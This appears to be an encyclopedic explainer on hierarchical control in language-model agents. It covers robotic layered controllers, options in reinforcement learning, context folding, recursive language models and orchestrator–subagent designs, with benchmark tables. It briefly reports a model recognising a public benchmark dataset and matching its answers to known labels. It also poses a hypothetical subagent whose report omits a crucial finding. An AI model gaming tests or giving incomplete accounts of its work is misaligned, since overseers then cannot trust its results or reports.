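# Hierarchical control architectures in language-model agents

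## What is hierarchical control, and why give it to a language-model agent?

In hierarchical control, one part of a system sets goals or limits for another part, which works out the detailed actions. The upper part usually decides less often and works from a more abstract description of the situation. Engineers have built robots this way since the 1980s. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) formalized the idea mathematically in the 1990s, and neuroscientists describe the human prefrontal cortex in similar terms. More recently, developers have applied it to agents built on language models, such as coding assistants that edit and test software with little supervision. Such agents can also run as a single loop with no upper level, and there is disagreement about when a second level is worth adding.

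### Language models and the agent loop

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability, P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce text, a program samples a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. The text the model can read when it produces its next output is called its context, which has a maximum length. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, call language models stateless because nothing persists from one call to the next. The surrounding software has to store whatever an agent needs from its past and put it back into the context.

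Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of blocks called layers. For each token, the network passes a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, through these layers. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ), where xₗ is the stream on entry to layer l. The formula leaves out that fₗ also depends on the streams of earlier tokens. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers added. The layers run in a fixed order for every token, and nobody assigns one of them the job of setting goals for the next, so they are not levels of control by design.

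A language model on its own can only produce text, but tools let it act. The model writes a call with parameters, the surrounding software executes the call, and the result can go into the next prompt (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). In an agent loop, the model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. In the common reason-and-act form, or ReAct, the model also writes reasoning between actions, and the loop ends when the model judges the task complete. A flat agent is one such loop with a single context, which grows with every action and result.

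Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework meant to provide a common vocabulary for the components around this loop. It describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and its decision procedure. Working memory holds what the current decision needs. Long-term memory holds past episodes, facts and procedures, with the procedures stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. External actions affect the world, while internal actions include retrieving from memory, reasoning and writing to long-term memory. In each cycle, the decision procedure proposes one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, selects one and executes it. In these terms, ReAct has no long-term memory and only proposes, while Tree of Thoughts, a method for searching over lines of reasoning, proposes several candidates, evaluates them and selects.

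A planning stage of this kind picks the next action and then the cycle starts over, so it is not yet a hierarchy. Soar, an older symbolic architecture that CoALA draws on, comes closer to one. When no action qualifies or several tie, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse, so a complicated task breaks into nested goals.

### What makes control hierarchical

The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* defines one level of a controller by three functions. Let S be the level's memory, P the reports that arrive from below and C the commands that arrive from above. The level then computes

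- remember: S × P × C → S, its next memory;
- command: S × P × C → C′, its commands to the level below;
- tell: S × P × C → P′, its report to the level above.

The running example there is a delivery robot that cannot stop, can only steer left, right or straight ahead, and has a single whisker for detecting obstacles. Its top level holds a list of named places but gets no whisker readings. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and passes them to the middle level with a limit of 200 steps. The middle level, which has no place names, steers towards the coordinates, turns left whenever the whisker touches something, and reports whether it has arrived.

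The two levels in this robot differ in four ways: how often they decide, how abstract their material is, what information they receive, and which one directs the other. People use "hierarchical" for each of these differences, but a system can have one without the others. A script that backs up an agent's files every hour works on a slower time scale than the agent and controls nothing. A summariser that shortens each tool result to one line handles more abstract material than the agent does, but it works at the same pace and doesn't control anything either. Two subagents that search different folders have different information and equal rank. The guardrail agents that Weber describes have authority over other agents, because they check those agents' inputs and outputs against safety rules and can block an action. Such a checker may otherwise differ little from the agent it supervises, reading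 the same text and running just as often.

A component's speed and level of abstraction, even taken together, don't show whether it controls the others. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes a robot controller called ATLANTIS whose planner was its slowest component and reasoned furthest ahead. But a faster component, the sequencer, controlled the planner by deciding when to run it and sending it queries.

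Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, makes a similar separation for groups of agents, with axes for control, information flow, the assignment of roles and tasks, time scale, and communication structure. Moore concedes that the axes are not fully independent, and the list has no separate place for abstraction. The taxonomy does show that having many parts is not enough to make a system hierarchical. In a flock, each member adjusts its heading to its neighbours' until the headings agree; there is no fixed leader, though a well-informed member may lead for a while. Language-model agents can likewise divide a task among themselves by voting or auction. A set of equal modules may be specialised and well coordinated and still contain no hierarchy of control, which requires one part's output to restrict what another part may do. The other three differences often accompany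 authority, and much of the practical benefit of levels comes from them.

### Roots in robotics and reinforcement learning

Until the mid-1980s, the standard robot controller was a chain in which sensors fed a world model, the model fed a planner, and the plan drove the motors. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead divided the controller into levels, each meant to add a whole behaviour, from level 0, which avoids contact with objects, through wandering, exploring and map-building, up to reasoning about how objects behave. (Roboticists call these levels layers, but they are unrelated to the layers of a neural network.) A higher level could read data from the one below and substitute its own signals on the lower level's internal connections. The lower level kept running and received no input indicating that a higher level existed. If the higher level produced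 nothing in time, the robot still behaved sensibly, though less ambitiously. Within each level, the modules were equals with no central control.

This layered controller, which Brooks named the subsumption architecture, did very well at moving around without collisions but struggled with longer tasks. Gat reports that there is no record of Herbert, a robot built to fetch soda cans, ever completing a flawless run. Gat quotes the engineers Hartley and Pipitone on a likely cause, which is that upper levels interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody could design either independently. Hartley and Pipitone also found cases in which the low level should have overridden the high one. In a later robot, Tooth, which collected styrofoam cups, upper levels passed input or advice to lower levels without changing their internal workings. Tooth and a related robot ran dozens of trials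 without failing, though Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much harder.

Several groups then independently developed architectures with three levels. A fast controller connects sensors to motors, a sequencer switches between the controller's behaviours, and a deliberator does slow work such as planning. Gat explains the three levels by what each one stores. The controller keeps almost no internal state, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator stores predictions about the future. Stored state becomes outdated when the world changes, so each component stores only as much as it can keep accurate.

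Reinforcement learning supplied the formal version. In its standard setting an agent is in a state s from a set S, picks an action a from a set A, and receives a reward and a new state, one step at a time. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest extension of this setting that allows actions lasting many steps. They called such an action an option and defined it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

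- the initiation set I ⊆ S contains the states in which the option may start;
- the policy π: S × A → [0, 1] gives the probability of each action while the option runs;
- the termination condition β: S⁺ → [0, 1] gives the probability that the option ends on reaching a state, where S⁺ is S together with the state that ends the whole task.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate an option with opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. An upper-level policy, written μ, can therefore choose among single actions and long routines in the same way, picking a new option each time the previous one ends. In the simplest case, an option's policy and termination depend only on the current state.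 If an option stops after a set number of steps, its termination also depends on how long it has been running. Sutton and colleagues call options that depend on their own history semi-Markov.

Under this definition, the upper policy and the option may receive exactly the same state. Every policy over options, μ, determines a policy over single actions, which Sutton and colleagues write as flat(μ). Since the action taken in a state depends on which option is running, flat(μ) generally depends on the history as well as the state. A single policy with enough memory can therefore reproduce anything a two-level policy does. A flat language-model agent has that memory for as long as the whole record fits in its context, so the reasons for adding levels have to be cost, reliability and ease of learning.

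*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, traces the development of delegation between language models through two earlier systems. In Toolformer, a model learned when to call an external program in the middle of its text. In HuggingGPT, a language model planned a task and sent the parts to specialist models. Now a model commonly delegates to another agent that runs its own loop. According to *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), the upper policy is usually a planner that writes subgoals in plain text or a fixed format, and a separate executor carries them out.

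### One task, two designs

Suppose a company wants to move a large code base from version 2 of a database library to version 3. The code base has 600 files in 12 packages, and the two versions can run side by side during the move. Version 3 renames many functions, removes one, and returns times in UTC where version 2 returned local time. The company gives an agent the library's migration guide, access to the files and a test suite. (The task and its figures are invented.)

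A flat agent reads the guide, searches for uses of the library, then edits each file, runs the tests and fixes any failures. At the thirtieth file it finds a call to the removed function and writes a small wrapper to replace it. All of this goes into one context. If each file adds 3,000 tokens of code, edits and test output, the full job comes to 1.8 million tokens, and a model with a one-million-token context will run out of room a little past halfway. The software then has to cut or condense older entries. If that removes the wrapper from the record, the agent may write a second one at file 400 that behaves slightly differently.

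In the two-level version, the upper-level agent, called the orchestrator, divides the work. It reads the guide and the list of packages, decides the order of the packages, and specifies one shared wrapper. Then it starts a subagent for each package and gives it a written subgoal. For example, a subagent might be told to move the billing package to version 3, use the shared wrapper, and stop when the package's tests pass or after 300 tool calls. The subagent starts with a fresh context, uses about 150,000 tokens on its 50 files, and returns a 500-token report. Twelve such reports add 6,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context.

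The billing subgoal has the parts of an option: a start condition (the packages that billing depends on have moved), a policy (the subagent's behaviour), and an end condition (the tests pass or the calls run out). *ProLoop* (2026), a planning framework for robots, writes the context of such a lower level as W = [G, M, g, τ], where G is the overall goal, M is a list of earlier subgoals with what the system kept from each, g is the current subgoal, and τ is the record of actions and observations since g began. A flat agent's context would be G followed by every τ so far. Designs differ a good deal in what they put into M, and some would also withhold G from the subagent.

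A single model can be both planner and actor, as in *C-World* (2026), an environment for agents that operate computers. As planner, the model draws up a graph of subgoals and checks each step against it, and as actor it runs an ordinary ReAct loop. Commercial tools fall between flat and hierarchical designs. Weber, working largely from vendor documentation, finds that the coding agents of four major providers all use a ReAct loop that can delegate to subagents. Such an agent might do most of the migration itself and delegate only the difficult packages.

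### The case for levels, and the case against

Much of the argument for levels concerns context length. A long context can run out of room, and rereading it takes a lot of compute. A loop that adds c tokens per step and reads its whole context each time reads roughly cn²/2 tokens over n steps. Splitting the work into k equal parts with fresh contexts reduces this to cn²/(2k), a twelfth of the original in the migration, not counting what the orchestrator reads. Caching narrows the gap by reducing the compute needed for repeated reading.

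Errors also accumulate. If the agent gets each file right with probability 0.995, and mistakes are independent, it gets all 600 files right about 5 per cent of the time. It gets a single package of 50 files right about 78 per cent of the time. If the package's tests catch every mistake and the orchestrator reruns failed packages, it needs between 15 and 16 package runs on average to finish all twelve. This large gain comes from testing each package before moving on, so a flat agent that did the same would get most of it too. Neither design gets the gain if the tests are poor.

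The number of possible plans grows even faster. With 10 possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are 10¹² sequences. Suppose the task is divided into four stretches of three steps, with 10 possible subgoals for each stretch. The upper level then compares 10⁴ sequences of subgoals, and the lower level compares 10³ sequences of actions for each of the four stretches, which makes 14,000 sequences in total. This assumes that the upper level can evaluate a subgoal without working out the steps inside it, and that the right subgoals are on its list.

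*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared several ways of running an agent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Flat ReAct agents got sharply worse as tasks grew longer, while hierarchical execution declined much less. The pattern was similar on WebArena, which uses simulated websites. A flat loop with a plan in its context also declined sharply. Having a plan was often enough for short tasks, but on long ones it mattered that the program executing the plan followed its structure.

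A drawback of hierarchy is that information gets lost between levels. Suppose the billing subagent notices that times now arrive in UTC, corrects the invoices and reports that all tests pass. The report is true but omits the change to UTC, the one fact needed for work on the other eleven packages. The reporting package, whose tests don't check times, then goes into use with every figure shifted by several hours. A flat agent would at least have had the discovery in its context when it reached that package. Moore makes the general point that leaders lose touch with conditions on the ground without reports from below, and become a bottleneck when there are too many. Longer reports from subagents would keep the agent above them informed, but also make it a bottleneck.

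Coordination also takes effort. The orchestrator has to write twelve sets of instructions and read twelve reports, and each subagent may have to read the migration guide again. Central control creates a single point of failure, so a faulty specification for the wrapper would spread to every package. *The Horizon Gap* files 338 of its 584 works on how agents execute tasks under orchestration. That count shows how much research orchestration has attracted, but it is little evidence that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

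The most far-reaching objection is that better models may make the upper level unnecessary. Gat wrote in 1998 that a planner could sit inside the controller if it were fast enough relative to changes in the world. He rejected this only because nobody could build such a planner for realistic environments, a limit of the technology of the time that could change. Flat agents also seem to organise their work by subgoal already. *HiPER* (2026), which trains language-model agents with two explicit levels, began by inspecting successful runs by trained flat agents. Those runs fell into coherent stretches of action, each devoted to one subgoal, with few switches between them. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) likewise describes agents' work as nested goal loops, but stresses that this is a model of behaviour and does not assume a literal stack of goals inside the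 network.

*HiPER* argues for making the hidden structure explicit so that training can work on planning and acting separately. A sceptic could instead conclude that the structure arises without help. The ALFWorld results are consistent with both views, because the differences between designs were modest on short tasks and grew with task length. The length at which a flat agent starts to struggle depends on the model, and the 600-file migration might be short enough for a stronger model to handle without an explicit hierarchy.

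## What does each level of the agent see?

Each level of an agent can act only on the text in its own context, so the designer has to decide what each context contains. In the two-level migration, each subagent starts with a fresh context and returns a short report to the level above. A single model can get a similar effect by keeping a list of its past subgoals and dropping the actions it took to reach them. A very long input, such as a whole code base, can stay outside every context, in a file or a program variable, while the agent reads pieces of it. These choices set the context sensitivity of each level, meaning which information its decisions depend on and how far back that information goes.

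### Folding the history

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, write the flat agent and an agent with levels in the same notation. Let q be the task, aᵢ the model's output at step i (its reasoning and its tool call), and oᵢ the result of that call. The history before step i is hᵢ = (a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁). With π as the model's policy and τ as the whole run, the two agents are

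- flat: p(τ | q) = ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | q, hᵢ);
- folding: p(τ | q) = ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | q, F(hᵢ)).

The function F removes finished branches. A branch is a stretch of work on one subtask. The model opens it by calling the tool branch(description, prompt) and closes it by calling the tool return(message). Suppose one branch runs from step 2 to step 4 and another from step 5 to step 8. At step 11 the flat agent reads all ten outputs and their results, while the folding agent reads only (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₄, a₅, o₈, a₉, o₉, a₁₀, o₁₀). The calls that opened the branches are a₂ and a₅, and the messages they returned are in o₄ and o₈.

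F does not change an unfinished branch, so a model working inside one sees the main thread up to where the branch opened and everything it has done since. It therefore has more background than a subagent that starts from written instructions. Sharing the main thread also saves computation. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and when a branch closes, the software rolls this store back to the point where the branch opened. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, a stack of frames in which the model reads only the top frame. Each subproblem gets its own local context, and only the answer goes back to the parent.

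Suppose part of the database migration divides into ten subtasks, each a batch of six or seven files that takes 20,000 tokens to read, edit and test. A flat agent ends with a context of 200,000 tokens. A folding agent keeps only a 500-token summary of each finished batch. Its context is longest at the end of the tenth batch, when it holds nine summaries and one full record, or 9 × 500 + 20,000 = 24,500 tokens. The task description and the main thread's own reasoning add a little to both figures. Averaged over the run, the flat context is about 100,000 tokens long and the folded one about 12,250, for the same work.

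Since F only removes text, a folding agent never has more information than a flat agent that can fit the full history in its context. For example, if the summary of the first batch leaves out the change to UTC, no later branch will contain it. An information-theoretic argument against splitting contexts starts from this limit. Folding can still help if models use short contexts better than long ones, or if the saved tokens are used for more work. Limiting the planner's view can also keep untrusted text away from it.

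### Training an agent to fold

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters, to use the two tools. The agent plans in the main thread and carries out subtasks in branches, which can't open branches of their own. Its context holds 32,768 tokens, and with up to ten branches it can use about 327,000 in total. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, and used 680 questions for training and 150 for testing. They also tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass.

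The training method, FoldGRPO, extends a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, here eight, and each attempt earns a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. GRPO then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse ones less likely. FoldGRPO does this with the folded history as the model's input, and adds a penalty Q to particular tokens. The resulting weight of a token, its advantage, is

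A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R),

where clip forces a number into the range from 0 to 1, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group's rewards. Q is zero except in these cases:

- unfolded tokens: once the main thread fills more than half of the context limit, Q = −1 for all its tokens, except in turns that open a branch;
- work out of scope: if a second model, GPT-5-nano, judges that a branch went beyond its subtask, Q = −0.2 for all tokens in that branch;
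- failure: Q = −1 for all tokens in a turn whose tool call failed.

If four of the eight attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and a token in a successful attempt normally has an advantage of 1. The advantage drops to 0.6 in an out-of-scope branch, and a penalty of −1 lowers it to −1, the same as for a token in a failed attempt. When an attempt fails, R is 0 and the clipping cancels any penalty, so the penalties only affect attempts that succeeded despite the fault. None of the penalties scores the content of a summary, which makes training harder because the summary's value may depend on what happens many steps later.

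The table gives the percentage of tasks each version of the 36-billion-parameter agent solved on the first try. Whenever its context fills up, the summarising agent compresses it into a summary and continues from that, a method known as compaction.

| Agent | Longest context | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 32K | none | 28.6 | 43.6 |
| Flat | 32K | GRPO | 44.6 | 48.0 |
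| Flat | 327K | none | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| Flat | 327K | GRPO | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summarising | 32K | none | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Summarising | 32K | GRPO | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 32K | none | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folding | 32K | GRPO | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding | 32K | FoldGRPO | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Before training, the folding agent scored 42.0 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, below the 47.8 per cent scored by the flat agent with a long context. After training, it scored 62.0 per cent, above the trained flat agent's 54.0. This model evidently had to learn how to fold before folding helped.

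The 8-point lead is twelve questions out of 150, and the context design may not account for all of it. When both agents were trained with plain GRPO, the lead was 2.7 points, or four questions. The rest came from the penalties, and one of them, for failed tool calls, would suit a flat agent just as well. The folding agent also searched more, with 19.2 tool calls per question against 10.2.

The penalties changed how the agent worked. Under plain GRPO, its main thread on BrowseComp-Plus grew from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300, and it finished fewer runs within its limits. Under FoldGRPO, the main thread shrank to about 7,800 tokens, and the share of finished runs rose from 80.6 to 93.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues then joined up to 50 easy questions into one task. They let the folding agent open unlimited branches and gave the flat agent a limit of a million tokens. The advantage of folding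 grew with the number of questions. At 50 questions, the folding agent opened 32.6 branches on average, though it had trained with at most ten.

On SWE-bench Verified, the trained folding agent led the trained flat agent by 0.6 points, or three issues out of 500. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark flawed in September 2026, after an OpenAI audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The result still shows that an agent with a tenth of the context can perform about as well as a flat one, but it is no evidence that folding makes an agent better at programming.

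### What should remain of a finished subgoal

An agent that folds also divides its task into subgoals, and the division might be what helps. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, separated the two effects. Their agent uses a single model, GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a subgoal before it acts. Its context has the form

m = (g₀, s₀, …, gₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, gₙ, aₙ₀, oₙ₁, …),

where each g is a subgoal, each s is a summary of what happened under it and whether the agent achieved it, and the actions and observations at the end belong to the current subgoal. If the agent needs the full record of an old subgoal, for instance to find out why it failed, it can call a function that puts the record back.

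The comparison used Tyreworld, a text-based task in which the agent changes a car wheel. A flat agent succeeded in 10 per cent of cases. An agent that wrote subgoals but kept every past detail succeeded in 40 per cent. Replacing the details of finished subgoals with summaries raised this to 60 per cent. The test was probably very small, since every success rate on it is a multiple of ten, and the 20-point gain from summaries may mean two problems.

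How the agent discards details also matters. When Hu and colleagues kept only the last observation from each finished subgoal instead of a written summary, success fell to 30 per cent, below the agent that kept everything. Removing the retrieval function lowered success by 10 points but left the average share of goals achieved about the same. Across five tasks, the full system succeeded in 42 per cent of cases and the flat agent in 21 per cent, though the full system did no better on a task about carrying balls between rooms. All runs stopped after 30 steps, so the flat agent probably did worse because of irrelevant detail in its context rather than a lack of space. On a block-stacking task, less than a tenth of its actions were valid after step 20. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and current models may not start to fail so early.

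Later systems support the same conclusion about what to keep. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compared ways of managing context for an agent that runs experiments to beat its own best result. In the first tenth of the iterations, folding, compaction and the baseline all produced a new best about 35 or 36 per cent of the time. After that, the rates were 12.0 per cent for folding, 10.2 for the baseline and 9.7 for compaction. Folding reduced each past attempt to a short note on the strategy and its outcome, so notes on an average of 42 attempts fitted into about 12,100 tokens. Compaction did slightly worse than the baseline, so a shorter context was evidently not enough without a usable record of earlier attempts. In *MEMENTO* (2026), an agent that carried notes past the end of its first context window scored 8.3 points higher than one limited to a single window, but folding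 was only slightly more accurate than compaction.

Some designs never permanently discard anything. *U-Fold* (2026) describes an agent for conversations with users that stores the full history and extracts the relevant parts for each new request. Its advantage over a flat agent was larger when the flat agent's context grew longer. *Folio* (2026) also keeps the raw text recoverable, and in one case its system reduced a context from 351,000 tokens to 83,000 in under a second. But retrieval helps only if something prompts the agent to look. In the migration, a summary that never mentions times gives the agent no reason to reopen the first batch. *Folio* also cites findings that using fewer tokens does not always lower the bill, because changing the early part of a context can force the provider to process the rest again.

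### Keeping a long input outside the context

Folding shortens a history the agent produced itself, but a task may also come with too much text to read at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store such an input as a variable in a Python session. At first the upper model sees only the variable's length, a short extract and instructions for using it. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces, calls a language model on the pieces and stores the results in more variables. Only a short excerpt of what the code prints enters the upper model's context. The run ends when the code sets a variable called Final.

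An ordinary orchestrator writes out an instruction for each subagent, which limits how many it can start. When the upper model writes code instead, a two-line loop can call a model on every line of a document, or on every pair of lines. If each turn adds c tokens to a context of K tokens, the upper model has at most K/c turns, but each turn can launch thousands of calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the upper model and GPT-5-mini as the lower one. At depth 0 the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call plain models, and at greater depths those models can have their own Python sessions. The table gives scores in per cent.

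| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| CodeQA, questions about code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG, labelling and counting lines | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, comparing pairs of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

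On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from moving the input out of the context, and adding a lower level of models helped little. An existing coding agent, OpenCode, scored 94.0 on the BrowseComp-Plus documents once it had them in a file. Calls to lower-level models mattered on the OOLONG tasks, where nearly every line contributes to the answer and a keyword search can't find the relevant ones. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 alone failed even though the input fitted easily into its context of 272,000 tokens.

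More depth did not always help. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, accuracy on CodeQA fell from 66.0 per cent at depth 0 to 44.0 per cent at depth 3. The model often made syntax errors, and each added level gave it another chance to do so. The median run cost less than a run of the base model, but a few very long runs raised the average cost.

The OOLONG scores call for some caution because a high score may not always reflect careful reading. While testing another context-management system on that benchmark, *LCM* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the public dataset behind the questions and matched its answers to the known labels. *LCM* excluded those runs from its scores, and its finding concerns a different model from GPT-5.

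### Do better long-context models make folding unnecessary?

Several current models accept a million tokens, five times what the flat agent needs for the ten batches of the migration, and they have become very good at finding facts in long texts. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's test of retrieving eight hidden items from texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to a million.

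An agent has to find facts, but it also has to know what a file contains after forty edits. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) call this state tracking. They tested 30 models on it and on pattern learning (inferring a regularity from many examples), using inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At the longest length, frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recalled facts almost perfectly, but they were often no better than a naive baseline on several simple tracking tasks, such as following balls under cups as someone swaps them. Some models lost up to 80 per cent of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The models were told not to use code, so an agent that can run a script or reopen the file should do better than these results suggest. Yen and colleagues did not test Astra.

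How well a model handles a long text depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some basic tasks of 128,000 tokens, but their performance dropped sharply as the tasks got harder. Training on longer texts may not fix this by itself, since *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that longer training windows improved language modelling up to a point and then made it worse.

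Long contexts also change how agents behave. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four open models often stopped search tasks long before their context was full, with either no answer or a wrong answer they had expressed doubts about. This happened more often as failed searches piled up in the context. Telling the model to keep searching made almost no difference.

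Xia and colleagues then compared a flat agent with seven ways of managing the context, including the folding scheme of Sun and colleagues. With Qwen3.5, folding scored highest, averaging 64.9 per cent over three benchmarks against 54.4 for the flat agent. With GLM-4.7, folding averaged 57.5, above the flat agent's 51.8 but below the other six methods, the best of which was compaction at 60.4. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3.5's stronger general ability as an agent, since folding requires the model to decide when to delegate. They report a similar trend in one other model, but three models are weak evidence for a general rule.

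Much of the gain seems to come from the agent working for longer. On BrowseComp, a live web search test, folding with Qwen3.5 raised the number of tool calls from 21.7 to 57.4. On a benchmark where agents stopped early less often, running the flat agent several times, discarding doubtful answers and taking a vote matched or beat the best context management for the same number of tool calls.

An agent can also keep its context short without having levels. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain loop with frequent compaction. They report little or no loss of accuracy with short contexts, commonly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. On software tasks, performance did not collapse even when the models took only one action per context. On three open models, generating a token with a context window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6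 to 7 times as much as with one of 16,000. This is a reason to keep contexts short even if models become good at reading long ones, but it favours compaction as much as folding. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, folding scored 4.0 points higher than compaction on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified when both were trained with GRPO.

Longer contexts still help in some work. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a million-token context and with a 200,000-token context on 42 tasks lasting up to twelve hours. Both versions could keep notes and files outside the context. The version with the larger context scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. An agent learns from experience over such long runs, and it may be hard to tell in advance which details will matter later. A designer can also use a larger window to keep longer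 summaries. With summaries of 5,000 tokens instead of 500, the migration agent's context would peak at 65,000 tokens, and the change to UTC would be more likely to survive in one of the summaries.

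## How do engineers divide planning from action?

When the levels of an agent have separate contexts, they can cooperate only through what they pass to each other. A designer has to choose what the higher level sends down, such as a subgoal in plain text, a line of code or a set of numbers, and what the lower level sends back. The designer also has to choose which component decides that a subgoal is finished and what triggers a new plan. In the database migration, the orchestrator sends written instructions and gets short reports back. A subgoal ends when the tests pass or the tool calls run out, and a report of failure leads the orchestrator to change its plan. Designers make these choices differently for other systems, especially robots, which may fall over or hit something while a language model is still producing its answer.

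### Planner and executor

In the simplest division, a planner writes a list of steps and an executor carries them out. Weber calls a system "planner-executor" only if the executor also returns feedback, which the planner uses to revise the plan and delegate again.

*HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for household robots in which both levels are language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on the robot. If someone asks the robot to put all the clothes from the floor into the drawer, a helper agent reduces the request to the search term "clothes" and looks it up in the robot's map or camera view. The upper planner receives the list of matching objects and writes a subtask for each one in plain English. The lower planner turns each subtask into numbered lines of pseudocode. To move a pillow from the floor to the couch, for example,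 it might write `move_to('pillow', 'floor')`, `pick_up('pillow', 'floor')`, `move_to('couch')`, `put('pillow', 'couch')` and `done()`.

Plain text suits the upper planner, which has to work out what "clothes" means in a given room. The lower planner writes for software that recognises only a fixed set of function names. Korchemnyi and colleagues chose a code-like format partly because it discourages the model from replacing move_to with a synonym such as go_to. The system receives information about the room before the upper planner divides the task, and the robot carries out the actions at the end. The plan can fail if that information was incomplete or the room changes.

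Chen, Schott and Zhong (2026), in *TypeGo*, measured how much a lack of feedback can hurt a planner's performance. They tested several planners on a four-legged robot, with ten trials per task. In one task, the robot had to go to a hallway, but the path was blocked. The correct response was to report the failure. A planner that wrote one complete plan at the start never succeeded, because it received no sign that the robot was stuck. A ReAct agent, which did get feedback, succeeded in seven of its ten trials.

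But the fixed plan did better when the robot had to find a chair in the hallway and photograph it. It sent the robot to the hallway first and succeeded in nine trials. The ReAct agent tended to inspect chairs already in view and succeeded in six. The difference could easily be chance. Still, Chen and colleagues point out that agents planning one step at a time have a known bias towards whatever looks promising nearby, so replanning more often is not always an improvement.

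### Orchestrator and subagents

An orchestrator can run several subagents at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator for answering research questions, which works as follows:

1. The orchestrator thinks about the question and saves its plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several subagents, usually three to five at once. Each one gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and a description of where its task ends.
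3. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next search and eventually returns its findings.
4. The orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether they are sufficient. If not, it changes its strategy or starts more subagents.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

Early versions of Anthropic's system showed that subagents need detailed instructions. When the orchestrator told them to research the semiconductor shortage without giving more detail, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The orchestrator also poorly matched effort to the question, sometimes starting 50 subagents for a simple one. Anthropic's engineers added rules to its prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a fact and more than ten subagents for complex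 research.

In the June 2025 version, the orchestrator waited for each batch of subagents to finish before it continued. This kept coordination simple, but the orchestrator couldn't redirect a subagent that had misunderstood its task, and one slow search could delay the whole system.

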